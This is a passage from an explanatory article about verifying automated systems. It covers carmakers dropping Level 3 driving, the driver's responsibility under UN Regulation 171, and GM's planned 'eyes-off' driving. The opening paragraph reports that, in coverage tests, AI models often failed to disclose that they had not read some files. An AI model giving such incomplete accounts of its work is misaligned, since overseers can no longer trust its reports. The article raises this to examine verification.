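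Stopping is also easier to verify than honest reporting, because the logs record whether the agent ran the switch. In the coverage tests described earlier, models from Anthropic and OpenAI often failed to disclose that they hadn't read some files. A published rule is therefore a reason to expect honesty only if tests show that the model follows it.

### Carmakers change their plans for Level 3

In early 2026 Mercedes-Benz left its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, out of the updated S-Class, and BMW dropped its own from the revised 7 Series. The reasons given were low customer demand and high production costs. Both companies put more emphasis on Level 2 assistance, which works on more roads.

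Neither company attributed its retreat to the difficulty of handing control back to drivers, so the retreat isn't evidence that this was the cause. A system that worked only on certain motorways, often at limited speeds, may have offered too little for its price.

Moving from a Level 3 car to a Level 2 car changes who is responsible. UN Regulation 171, available on EUR-Lex, treats Level 2 systems as performing only part of the driving, and the driver remains responsible throughout. A more capable Level 2 car may drive itself in more places, but the customer loses the guaranteed seconds to take over.

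General Motors, by contrast, announced in October 2025 that it would introduce "eyes-off" driving in 2028, starting with the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ. Drivers will be able to look away from the road, so the car will need a way to bring their attention back to it.
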